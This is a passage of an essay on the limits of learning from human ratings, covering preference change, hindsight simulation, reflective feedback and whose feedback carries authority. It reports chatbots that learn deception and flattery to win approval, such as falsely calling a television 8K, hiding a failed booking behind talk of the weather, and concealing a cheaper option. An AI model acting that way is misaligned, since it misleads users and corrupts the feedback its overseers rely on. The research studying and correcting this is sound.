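Parfit's distinction helps with another of their examples. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. Her first instruction was meant to hold even if her wishes changed, so the later request doesn't simply replace it. But she is a competent adult who may reconsider, so the assistant could remind her of the instruction and ask whether she wants to cancel it.

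L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences, such as having a first child, change people in ways they can't foresee. Beforehand, they know neither what the experience will be like nor what they will care about afterwards. This weakens the authority of their initial preferences, because they may not understand the alternative. But having had the experience doesn't automatically give their later preferences authority, since Bob's conversion also taught him what it is like to be a conspiracy theorist.

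Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that people facing such choices should combine the preferences of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Suppose present Bob has weight w and converted Bob has weight 1 − w, and each judges the whole sequence of n steps. The combined value of conversion is

w(−100n) + (1 − w)(100n) = 100n(1 − 2w)

Conversion is now bad whenever present Bob has more than half the weight, however long it lasts. Under the real-time objective, present Bob's objection counted only once, while converted Bob's later approval kept adding up. But the result now depends on the weight w, which can't be determined from Bob's ratings. It is also unclear why converted Bob should have any weight when he would exist only because the system created him.

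### Persuasion and manipulation

How Alice's preference changed seems to matter more than any of these weights. She might change her mind after a doctor tells her that her health has improved. Or her assistant might learn that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she might end up content with a bad diet. She makes the same request in both cases, but only the doctor's news gives the assistant a good reason to drop her original instruction.

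The scores in a dynamic-reward model don't record whether influencing someone's preferences is desirable. Carroll and colleagues observe that the influence can seem desirable if the same scores come with a different story. Suppose Bob is a student who dreads mathematics, hates his first lesson and then comes to love the subject. As in the earlier example, the lessons score −100 once and +100 ever after, but most people would be glad that someone had taught him.

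Checking whether influence depends on false beliefs would catch the false booking confirmation, but not every case of manipulation. The weather in New York may really have been terrible, and a good travel agent might mention it. The assistant's remark was manipulative because it drew attention away from the failed booking.

A better test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew why the assistant was using it. If the user learned that the assistant mentioned the weather to avoid saying the booking had failed, they would no longer take the remark as travel advice. The student could know why the teacher chose an enjoyable first problem and still learn from it. The would-be freelancer could know that the assistant asked about savings because many new freelancers run short of money, and still take the question seriously.

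This test has to apply before the change, because Bob, once converted, might approve of how the system converted him. But asking beforehand gives a lot of weight to what the person already believes. Someone raised in a closed sect might refuse to hear any outside argument, even though hearing one could help them greatly. An assistant can respect that refusal and still answer honestly if the person later asks a question. It shouldn't try to get around the refusal, even if it expects the person to be grateful afterwards.

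Training on ratings takes none of this into account unless developers add it. They can at least avoid treating approval as evidence that the influence behind it was good. Bob's ratings after his conversion may be sincere, but the system would have received them whether or not the conversion was good for him.

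## Whether hindsight and reflection can be built into feedback

Developers usually collect a rating straight after an answer, when the user knows least about how the advice will turn out. They could instead wait until the user has seen the result, or help the user think the question through before rating the answer. Either change could bring stated preferences closer to what users would prefer on reflection, but they correct different mistakes.

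### Foresight and hindsight

Someone who rates career advice on the spot is also predicting how the new career will go, and the advice influences that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards an assistant for making the future look better than it will be. Unlike the judge in the software installation example, who couldn't see what the agent had done, this rater may have read the whole answer and still misjudge what will follow from it.

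Liang and colleagues compare two estimates of an answer's worth. Both average U, the utility a person gets from what happens after the conversation:

foresight value = average U, according to the person's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = average U, according to the predictions of a world model

A world model is any model that predicts events, and a language model can serve as one. An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the person more optimistic. It can't raise the hindsight value that way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input. Even a poor world model has this advantage, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

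In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a real or simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as resigning from a job. A world model then generates a likely outcome, and the judge sees it before giving the feedback used for training. This can show that advice was bad without anyone having to act on it in real life.

Liang and colleagues tested the method in an online shop, in restaurant recommendations and in a choice of online courses. In each setting the chatbot knew the price and eight features of three options, and the user had to ask about the features. Small Llama models played the chatbot, and a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, the judge and the world model. The researchers scored each decision by its true utility:

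- 0 if the user buys nothing
- −1 if the purchase lacks the feature the user needs
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

In one conversation, a customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one. Televisions A and C are both 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Television B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't include a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback says that B is also 8K, so the customer buys B.

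If the customer is 95% sure that B is 8K, their expected utility from buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, and they might well rate the chatbot 5 out of 5. But B doesn't meet their need, so the actual utility is −1. Buying C would have given a utility of 1,438/1,438 = 1, buying A 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and leaving the shop 0. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

The same thing happened on average. In the shop, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback with a reward model reached a mean satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a mean utility of −0.71, so its simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility 0.18. Under direct preference optimisation, utility was −0.51 with immediate feedback and again 0.18 with hindsight. Using the small chatbot model as its own world model made the simulated outcomes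 less accurate, but utility still reached 0.12 with the reward model. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

### When people learn the outcome

The simulations do not show whether real people would change their minds. Liang and colleagues gave 200 people a shopping scenario with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had each person ask one of two chatbots questions. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

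| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Mean true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The same people approved of a chatbot and then withdrew their approval, which is direct evidence that the studies of flattering advice lacked. A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings had no significant correlation with utility.

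This was an easy test for hindsight, though. The researchers chose the requirement, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted, and whether a television is 8K is a matter of fact. No one spent their own money, and the study took about five minutes. In the freelancing case, the outcome would take a year to appear, and the user might be unsure how to interpret it.

### What hindsight leaves out

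A simulated outcome is still a prediction, so it can be wrong. In the earlier example, resigning today had a 60% chance of +10 and a 40% chance of −20, for an average of −2. A world model that overestimated the chance of success at 70% would value resigning at 7 − 6 = +1. The assistant can't cause that error, but training would still teach it to recommend resigning.

A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that if it stops after N steps, a comparison between two ways of answering can be wrong by at most

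γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Suppose each month of a career scores between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, so that a whole career can score at most 10. After a simulated year the comparison could still be off by 2.5, and after three years by 0.2. A developer who simulates only the first lean months of freelancing may therefore train an assistant to be too discouraging.

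Judges who see only part of the outcome can also reward an assistant for hiding the rest. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model cost $950 and another $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The purchase had a utility of 770/950 = 0.81, but the customer learned only that the racks were adjustable, and so had no reason to complain. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone who left because the chatbot had wrongly ruled out every item would have stayed satisfied.

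Waiting for real outcomes has the same limitation, because it misses everyone who never discovers the error, such as the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and went on rating those conversations highly. A simulation can do better if it shows the judge facts that the user never learns, such as what the supposedly plotting colleagues were really doing, but this works only if the world model contains those facts.

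Hindsight doesn't help when the person's values have changed. Asking Bob after he has come to believe conspiracy theories would mean judging the system by his final preferences. Hindsight feedback corrects mistaken predictions, and it is most reliable when people would judge the outcome by the same standards before and after.

### Verdicts the user can check

A developer who can't simulate outcomes can at least ignore ratings from people who had no way of knowing the outcomes. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested small language models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to get simulated users' approval. A separate model selected these attempts based on the users' reactions.

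In a simulated shop, where users knew whether they had got the right product, the main problem was that an early version of the reader classified warm thanks from users who were giving up as praise. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from one to three of these misread failures on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the early version.

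With the later version, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by runs trained on the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they learned from were failures. Clear approval was so rare that they learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp hasn't established that this caused the decline.

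In a customer service setting, the customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done its task. They thanked it sincerely, and the reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations the reader kept were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of two models fell from 23% to 4%. Runs trained on the true outcome also fell, to 13%, and with three runs of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where runs trained on the true outcome ended at 35% and the others at 2%.

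Kongsilp concludes that a user's verdict is worth learning from only where the user could check the result. None of the runs applied this rule, and the shop and the customer service setting also differ in other ways. But the rule follows from the fact that a reaction can't contain information the user never had. A user can check whether code runs or whether a resignation letter sounds polite, but not yet whether freelancing will pay, so a thumbs-up on an answer about freelancing is at best evidence about its tone.

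The rule removes uninformed ratings without replacing them, so the remaining data may be lopsided. In the customer service runs trained on true outcomes, about three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most. The larger model's score rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% in a telecom setting it was never trained on. A developer who kept only checkable feedback might similarly get an assistant that improves at programming but gets worse at personal advice.

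### Help with thinking first

Someone can know everything that happened and still not have decided what they think of it. Blair, Larson and Law describe a method for such cases, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). A person judges a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and explains each judgment. A language model guesses which features the person relied on and suggests others to consider. The person replies, can revise their answers, and then judges the example that is hardest for the system to predict. A language model with the whole conversation as context then serves as that person's own reward model.

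In the 2024 paper's first study, 21 people said whether an agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards was behaving respectfully. The resulting reward models predicted their later judgments with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and the accuracies were 65% and 53%. The comparison version used only what people had said before they reflected, so some of the gain may come from having more information about each person rather than from reflection itself.

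The method seems most useful when people disagree. The first group used 12 different features to define respect, and only one pair of participants used the same set. A pooled model trained on 30 judgments from each participant did no better than chance. In the car study, where people agreed more, a similar model reached 77% accuracy, and simple models trained on one person's 30 judgments averaged 79%. Judging 30 scenarios took about seven minutes at the participants' average speed, while the dialogue took 18. So for a question on which people already have fairly clear views, labelling was faster and more accurate than the dialogue, though it relied on a ready-made list of each scenario's relevant features.

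People also forget what they decided on reflection once they go back to their usual habits. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension that brings up people's preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest a preference for avoiding them. It also asks whether particular videos match what the person wanted. It then steers the feed by simulating searches and likes in the background and by inserting or hiding videos.

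Fifteen people used either Compass or a version with a separate settings page for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the seven people with the settings page made one refinement in total. One of the seven forgot that the tool existed. Videos that matched what people had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of the Compass feeds and 20.3% of the other group's feeds.

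Barua and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the automatic steering, which ran 21.5 times per Compass user and 5.9 times per user of the other version. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds, but they didn't rate their time as significantly better spent. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the reminders help with forgetting than that the preferences were wise. Most of the preferences concerned topics that had just appeared on the screen. Few people set preferences about compulsive use or the pace of the feed, which they might care about more after reflecting longer on their habits.

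### A graph of wiser values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people to reflect on values instead of answers. They recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three contentious questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when answering. If someone offered a slogan, it pressed them about the personal experience behind it. It then summarised each person's value on a card. One person wanted to help the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective.

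Participants next read short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. A new value counts as wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, perhaps because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one. The answers form a moral graph, with an arrow from one value to another wherever most participants judged the second wiser in that context.

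The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. If one person judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value C wiser than A, then C also gets some credit for the first judgment. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It rose in this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This suggests that the method can pick up relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts, though it is a single example.

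The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. They also rated the process above one in which people vote on each other's written principles. But a procedure that people find fair may not produce good advice, and Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained a model on the graph.

### Suggestions that shape the answer

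All three methods determine what people reflect on, so they can steer people's views as well as help them reflect. GPT-4 wrote the stories for the moral graph so that each change of values would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have agreed because the stories were well told, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far such stories can sway people. In the orchard study, several participants told interviewers that the system's suggestions had changed or narrowed their idea of respect. Participants made the judgments used to test the reward models after their dialogue with the system, so the system was partly predicting views it had helped to form.

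Philosophers who doubt idealisation have long pointed out that the order in which people reflect on things can affect what they conclude. Researchers can measure this effect with these systems. Suppose half the participants get a suggestion about whether the agent picks up litter, and the other half get one about whether it stays out of its neighbours' orchards. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second end up treating picking up litter as part of respect, the choice of suggestion accounts for a difference of 40 percentage points.

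A gap between the groups' answers wouldn't by itself show manipulation, because a suggestion may have reminded people of something they really care about. The researchers could then give each group the other suggestion. If the gap closes, people probably needed to hear both suggestions. If it remains, the answers depend on which suggestion came first, and a developer shouldn't treat either group's answers as what people want on reflection.

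### Cost, delay and dropout

A thumbs-up takes a second, while the reflective dialogues took 16 to 18 minutes on average and the median participant spent 15 minutes on the moral graph. At the rate Liang and colleagues paid, about $13.50 an hour, a 16-minute dialogue costs $3.60, or $36,000 for 10,000 people. That is much less than a $500,000 contract for comparisons, but each dialogue covers only one person's view of one value in one setting, so developers would have to reserve the method for questions where people are undecided or disagree.

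Collecting real hindsight takes longer. Kongsilp suggests learning from users' later actions, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, which politeness does not affect. These actions happen within weeks, but the would-be freelancer may need a year to judge the advice, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model that gave it. The freelancer's judgment can still help train a new reward model, since the old answer and its result remain a valid example.

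Many users will have left by the time a developer asks them to look back. Only 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants returned after two years. Suppose a developer picks 1,000 users at random and asks them a year later about advice they received, and 600 reply, of whom 450 are glad of it. Approval is 75% among those who replied, but among all 1,000 it could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the other 400 were glad, to 85%, if all of them were. Paying people to reply would narrow that range more reliably than asking a larger sample with the same response rate.

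Even a small follow-up with users can show whether simulated hindsight can be trusted. If the world model predicted that 20% of users would regret resigning, but 45% of those who reply say they do, the developer should find out why before training on more of the model's simulations.

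## What gives a person's feedback authority over an AI's behaviour

With better feedback, a developer can learn more accurately what people think of an answer, but still needs a reason to act on it. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to fast for five days. The assistant gives clear instructions and warns people with diabetes not to try it. The developer asks 100 annotators whether this answer is harmful, and 40 say yes, but the developer's staff think the answer is fine. Whether the developer should change the assistant's behaviour depends on why it collected the votes.

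### Three roles for annotators

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. Under the extension model, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so they should answer as the designers would. Under the evidence model, they inform the designers about something that doesn't depend on the designers' opinions, such as a fact (whether five-day fasts injure people) or a community standard (how much risk most people would accept). Under the authority model, annotators are entitled to decide, as a "mini-legislature" for the wider population. Their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers still think the verdict is wrong.

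If annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgment, the 40 who called the fasting answer harmful made a mistake. If their votes are used as evidence of medical danger, they count for little unless those annotators know some medicine. If the votes are used as evidence of community standards, the finding is that 40% of annotators consider the answer harmful. Under the authority model with majority rule, the answer stands because 60 people accepted it, and the staff would have had to change it if a majority had called it harmful.

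The choice of model affects every stage of the work:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to treat a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Does this answer fit company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own labels | Take the majority and treat the rest as noise |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge, such as doctors | "Given what you know, could this injure someone?" | See whether annotators agree | Usually take the majority |
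| Evidence of community standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this too dangerous?" | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the assistant be able to give this answer?" | Don't expect agreement | Use a fair rule, with majority rule as a starting point |

Taking the majority view makes sense for factual questions because independent errors tend to cancel out. If five doctors judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, and adding more doctors lowers that figure further.

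Agreement between annotators is a sign of quality only when there is one right answer. A developer surveying the community's standards would ruin the results by removing everyone who disagreed with the staff. Removing people who contradict themselves is different, since their ratings may not express a view.

Coyne finds that published projects often mix these roles. In 2022, OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. They also tested whether annotators could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which suggests they wanted independent knowledge as well. The same year, Anthropic researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat channel, which made the annotators' judgments less independent.

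Feedback can sometimes draw authority from more than one source. People may accept a jury's verdict both because the jurors probably got it right and because the court chose them at random. But annotators can't represent the public if the designers selected them for agreeing with the company. A company that claims they do can also shift blame unfairly. If someone is injured by following an answer about fasting, the company can blame its "independent" annotators, even though it controlled their verdict.

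### Splitting annotation by dimension

A single rating often covers several questions that call for annotators to play different roles. Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators and instructions. Designers can choose the assistant's style, because there is no correct style and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Whether a word is offensive depends on the community's standards, and whether a medication dose is safe is a matter of fact. For political controversies, Coyne favours letting representatives of the public decide.

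In the freelancing example, asking separate questions would stop 75 votes for a warm answer from also counting as 75 votes for its financial predictions. But this may not be enough, because people's judgments of one quality affect their judgments of another. PRISM participants, for instance, tended to see longer replies as more factual. It would be safer to have someone who knows about freelance incomes check the predictions without seeing the compliments around them.

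The developer then has to combine the scores. Suppose the flattering answer scores 0.9 for tone and 0.2 for accuracy, and the candid one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If tone has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, the totals are

flattering: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

candid: 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.4w

The flattering answer wins if tone gets more than about 64% of the weight. Coyne leaves open how to set such weights, and suggests asking whether designers, evidence or representatives should determine them. Someone would still have to choose among those options. But an overall rating also contains a weighting, which is hidden. Splitting the rating makes the weighting explicit so that people can dispute it, which may justify the extra computation.

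Sorting questions into dimensions can also be hard. One of Coyne's political examples is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Representatives could reasonably decide whether the assistant should discuss the topic, but a vote for a false answer shouldn't bind anyone, because voting can't change who won.

### When preferences are evidence of welfare

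Economists also need a reason to act on people's preferences, and some of them use a version of the evidence model. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. They argue that preferences are still reliable indicators of what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions for treating a choice as evidence of this kind:

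- The person has true beliefs about the available alternatives.
- The person is competent to judge what would contribute to their well-being.
- The person is choosing in order to promote their own well-being.

Someone who drinks poison believing it to be harmless fails the first condition. Someone in emotional distress may fail the second. A mildly hungry person who gives a sandwich to a starving stranger fails the third, because the choice doesn't show that going hungry is good for the giver.

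A thumbs-up can fail all three. The user sees one answer and may not know what a better one would have included. Users of the simulated booking assistant didn't know their booking had failed. Competence depends on the subject, since people can usually tell whether a letter sounds like them but may not notice that constant reassurance is making them more anxious.

Users may also be trying to help someone else. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Among the 152 who had written comments about answers, the most common main reason for doing so was to contribute to AI development. That resembles giving away the sandwich, though people may have different reasons for clicking thumbs up or down. Paid annotators clearly fail the third condition, because they judge answers to other people's questions.

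*Why Satisfy Preferences?* (Hausman, 2012) concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that aren't good evidence of welfare. This seems right for ratings but too strong for requests, which an assistant can have reason to follow simply out of respect for the user's choice.

The evidential account also needs a way to tell when its conditions hold. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment is good for people and illness is bad. Hersch objects that platitudes can support other measures of well-being just as well, including surveys of life satisfaction. Suppose users give the flattering answer about freelancing more thumbs-up ratings, but a year later the people who got the candid answer are more satisfied with their lives. If both measures fit the platitudes, the developer can't use the account to decide which to believe.

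A developer can partly answer this by asking how well each measure meets the conditions. The people in the later survey know how freelancing turned out, so their replies are better informed than the original clicks. But this doesn't show that either measure is accurate enough to act on. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) argues that using even self-interested preferences as evidence of well-being needs a better defence.

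Other philosophers still hold that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues for this view. Even on this view, an uninformed thumbs-up would be only a clue to what the user would prefer with better information.

### Authority over oneself and over others

As the argument from respect implies, users have authority over their own affairs even when they judge their own welfare badly. If a thumbs-up changed only how the assistant treated the user who clicked it, that authority would cover most of the click's effects, provided the user knew what the click did.

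When a developer uses a user's click to train a shared model, the click also affects the advice given to other people, who never gave that user any say over it. The click may still be useful evidence, since what helps one person often helps another, but it doesn't give a user who enjoys flattery the right to have the assistant flatter everyone else.

Users as a group have a better claim to shape a product they all use, but those who give feedback may not represent the rest. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely than others to have given thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. The sample isn't enough to establish who gives feedback in general, partly because the researchers recruited some respondents through AI forums.

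Frequent raters have more influence. Suppose five of 100 users each rate 40 answers a month, and the other 95 each rate one. The five supply 200 of the 295 ratings, or 68%. A developer could give each user equal total weight, but this would still leave out users who never rate answers.

Users have the least authority over how an AI treats third parties. Someone may love a message that accuses their sister of lying, but their thumbs-up doesn't show that the message treats her fairly, and it can't waive her claim to fair treatment. She may never have used the assistant, and Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that people had to use ChatGPT before its interface would let them give feedback, which shut out non-users affected by its answers. Users don't seem to speak up for non-users often either, since social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed reasons for writing a comment.

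### What users agree to when they click

A user who knowingly contributes ratings to training has at least agreed to that use, but many users have little chance to do so knowingly. In most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined, nothing indicated what would happen to the feedback, including whether it would help train the model for all users or only adjust recommendations for the person giving it. Where there was a disclaimer, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and some products had already sent the vote by then.

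When users don't know how their feedback will be used, the quality of the evidence suffers as well as their consent. A user who thinks a thumbs-up adjusts only their own assistant might give one to sarcastic jokes that they would never recommend for a stranger in distress. If the developer treats that rating as a vote on how the assistant should talk to everyone, the developer misreads what the user meant.

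Longer disclaimers probably won't fix this. The eBay users in the same study found a test disclaimer clear, but some said they were unlikely to read it in real life, and most said it didn't change their understanding of how the company would use their data. People would at least see a few words beside the thumbs buttons, such as "helps train the assistant for everyone", before they click.

Several participants also wanted to be able to withdraw feedback, for example if they had sent it in the heat of the moment. ChatGPT's interface didn't allow this in 2023, even if users had since learned something new. A developer can easily delete a rating before training, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder.

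A user's consent, even if fully informed, permits the company to use their rating but doesn't give them authority over people who haven't consented.

### Adding up people with different stakes

Suppose 60 out of 100 people each gain 1 from answer A rather than answer B, and the other 40 each lose 10. Choosing A changes average welfare by

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

If everyone votes for the answer that is better for them, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of A.

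*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons of responses therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This benefits most users slightly, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

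A better algorithm can't solve this from the votes alone. If the 40 people each lost only 0.5, choosing A would raise average welfare by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank answers by average welfare, even with unlimited data.

They also prove the voting result that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on, which is that standard reward modelling ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to appear, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted wins match its actual wins, apart from the effect of a small penalty on large scores, so answers that win more often end up with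 higher scores.

In the earlier example of three answers about freelancing, 60 of the 100 annotators preferred the flattering answer, but the candid one won the Borda count. The candid answer won 40% of its comparisons with the flattering answer and all of those with the vague one, averaging 70%. The flattering answer won 60% of its comparisons with each of the others.

That may sound like good news, but the method has no tendency to favour candour. Suppose encouragement really is what the 60 need:

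| Answer | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Candid | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Vague | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

In every pair, the majority now prefers the answer with the higher average value, yet the reward model still ranks the candid answer first. Combining majority verdicts can therefore produce the wrong order even when each verdict is correct, which is a separate problem from the fact that majorities can be wrong about welfare.

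The Borda order does match average welfare when people's differences from the average are independent and follow the same random pattern for every answer. That might be roughly true of small differences in taste, but it isn't true of the Pell Grant, because one group has far more at stake in one kind of answer.

Borda counts can also reward annotators for misreporting their preferences. In the original example, the candid answer beat the flattering one by 140 points to 120. If 21 of the 60 annotators who like the flattering answer best had ranked the candid one last instead of second, the flattering answer would have won by 120 points to 119. Annotators working separately could hardly coordinate this, but an organised group of users might.

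A developer could ask people how much they stand to gain or lose, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data, such as users' incomes, may be affecting their choices. But it can't reliably show that the 40 people lose 10 each, so someone has to ask them.

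### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public what rules an assistant should follow. In 2023 Anthropic described Collective Constitutional AI, in which the public helped write the principles used to train a model. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on the company's own principles.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After internal review, it adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

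In Coyne's terms, these participants provided evidence of public opinion but had no authority, because OpenAI could reject any proposal it disagreed with. OpenAI had some reason to keep that power, because participants judged answers to particular prompts without considering whether a permissive rule might allow large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked the final proposals with the participants, so it may have misread what they wanted. Participants also had to be able to read English. OpenAI thinks future methods should give people more time to deliberate.

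Deliberation could reveal what a vote hides, such as how much poorer students would lose. It takes a lot of time, so in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could deliberate on people's behalf. They had 746 people each help divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion with four AI agents, by having an agent interview and speak for them, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

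Most people preferred taking part themselves, but they liked having an agent better than the single AI. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction ratings between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in fairness ratings. These ratings measure how people felt about the process, not whether it produced good policy. The direct discussions included no other humans, so they can't show how people respond to someone who would be harmed by a decision.

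The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent spoke later, or if they had told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Some AI models were also more influential than others. Such a system could therefore favour people who know how to instruct an agent, much as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour people who click often. Stating a preferred budget in numbers also increased a person's influence, and plainly stated numbers helped more than exaggerated ones. This is encouraging for any attempt to ask people what they stand to lose, though real people may exaggerate more skilfully.

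Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to discuss with the public what AI systems are for, as well as how they answer. A student rating the college chatbot can choose between two replies but can't question whether a school should use it to advise students at all. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) proposes turning people's experiences with AI into evaluations that could influence decision-makers, though this would not give the public the power to decide.

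*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) goes further and calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would have a stronger claim to authority than a company's survey, and it could include people who don't use AI. But a representative assembly would reproduce the 60–40 split, so the majority could still outvote the people with most to lose. The assembly would need to hear from those people before voting, and perhaps adopt a rule against imposing severe losses on a few for small gains to many.

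An assembly could not examine every answer, but after doctors advised it on the dangers of fasting, it might set a rule for how risky a practice an assistant may explain to adults. Annotators would then apply that rule to particular answers, following the assembly's judgment instead of the company's. The user who asked about the five-day fast would still decide whether to try it.
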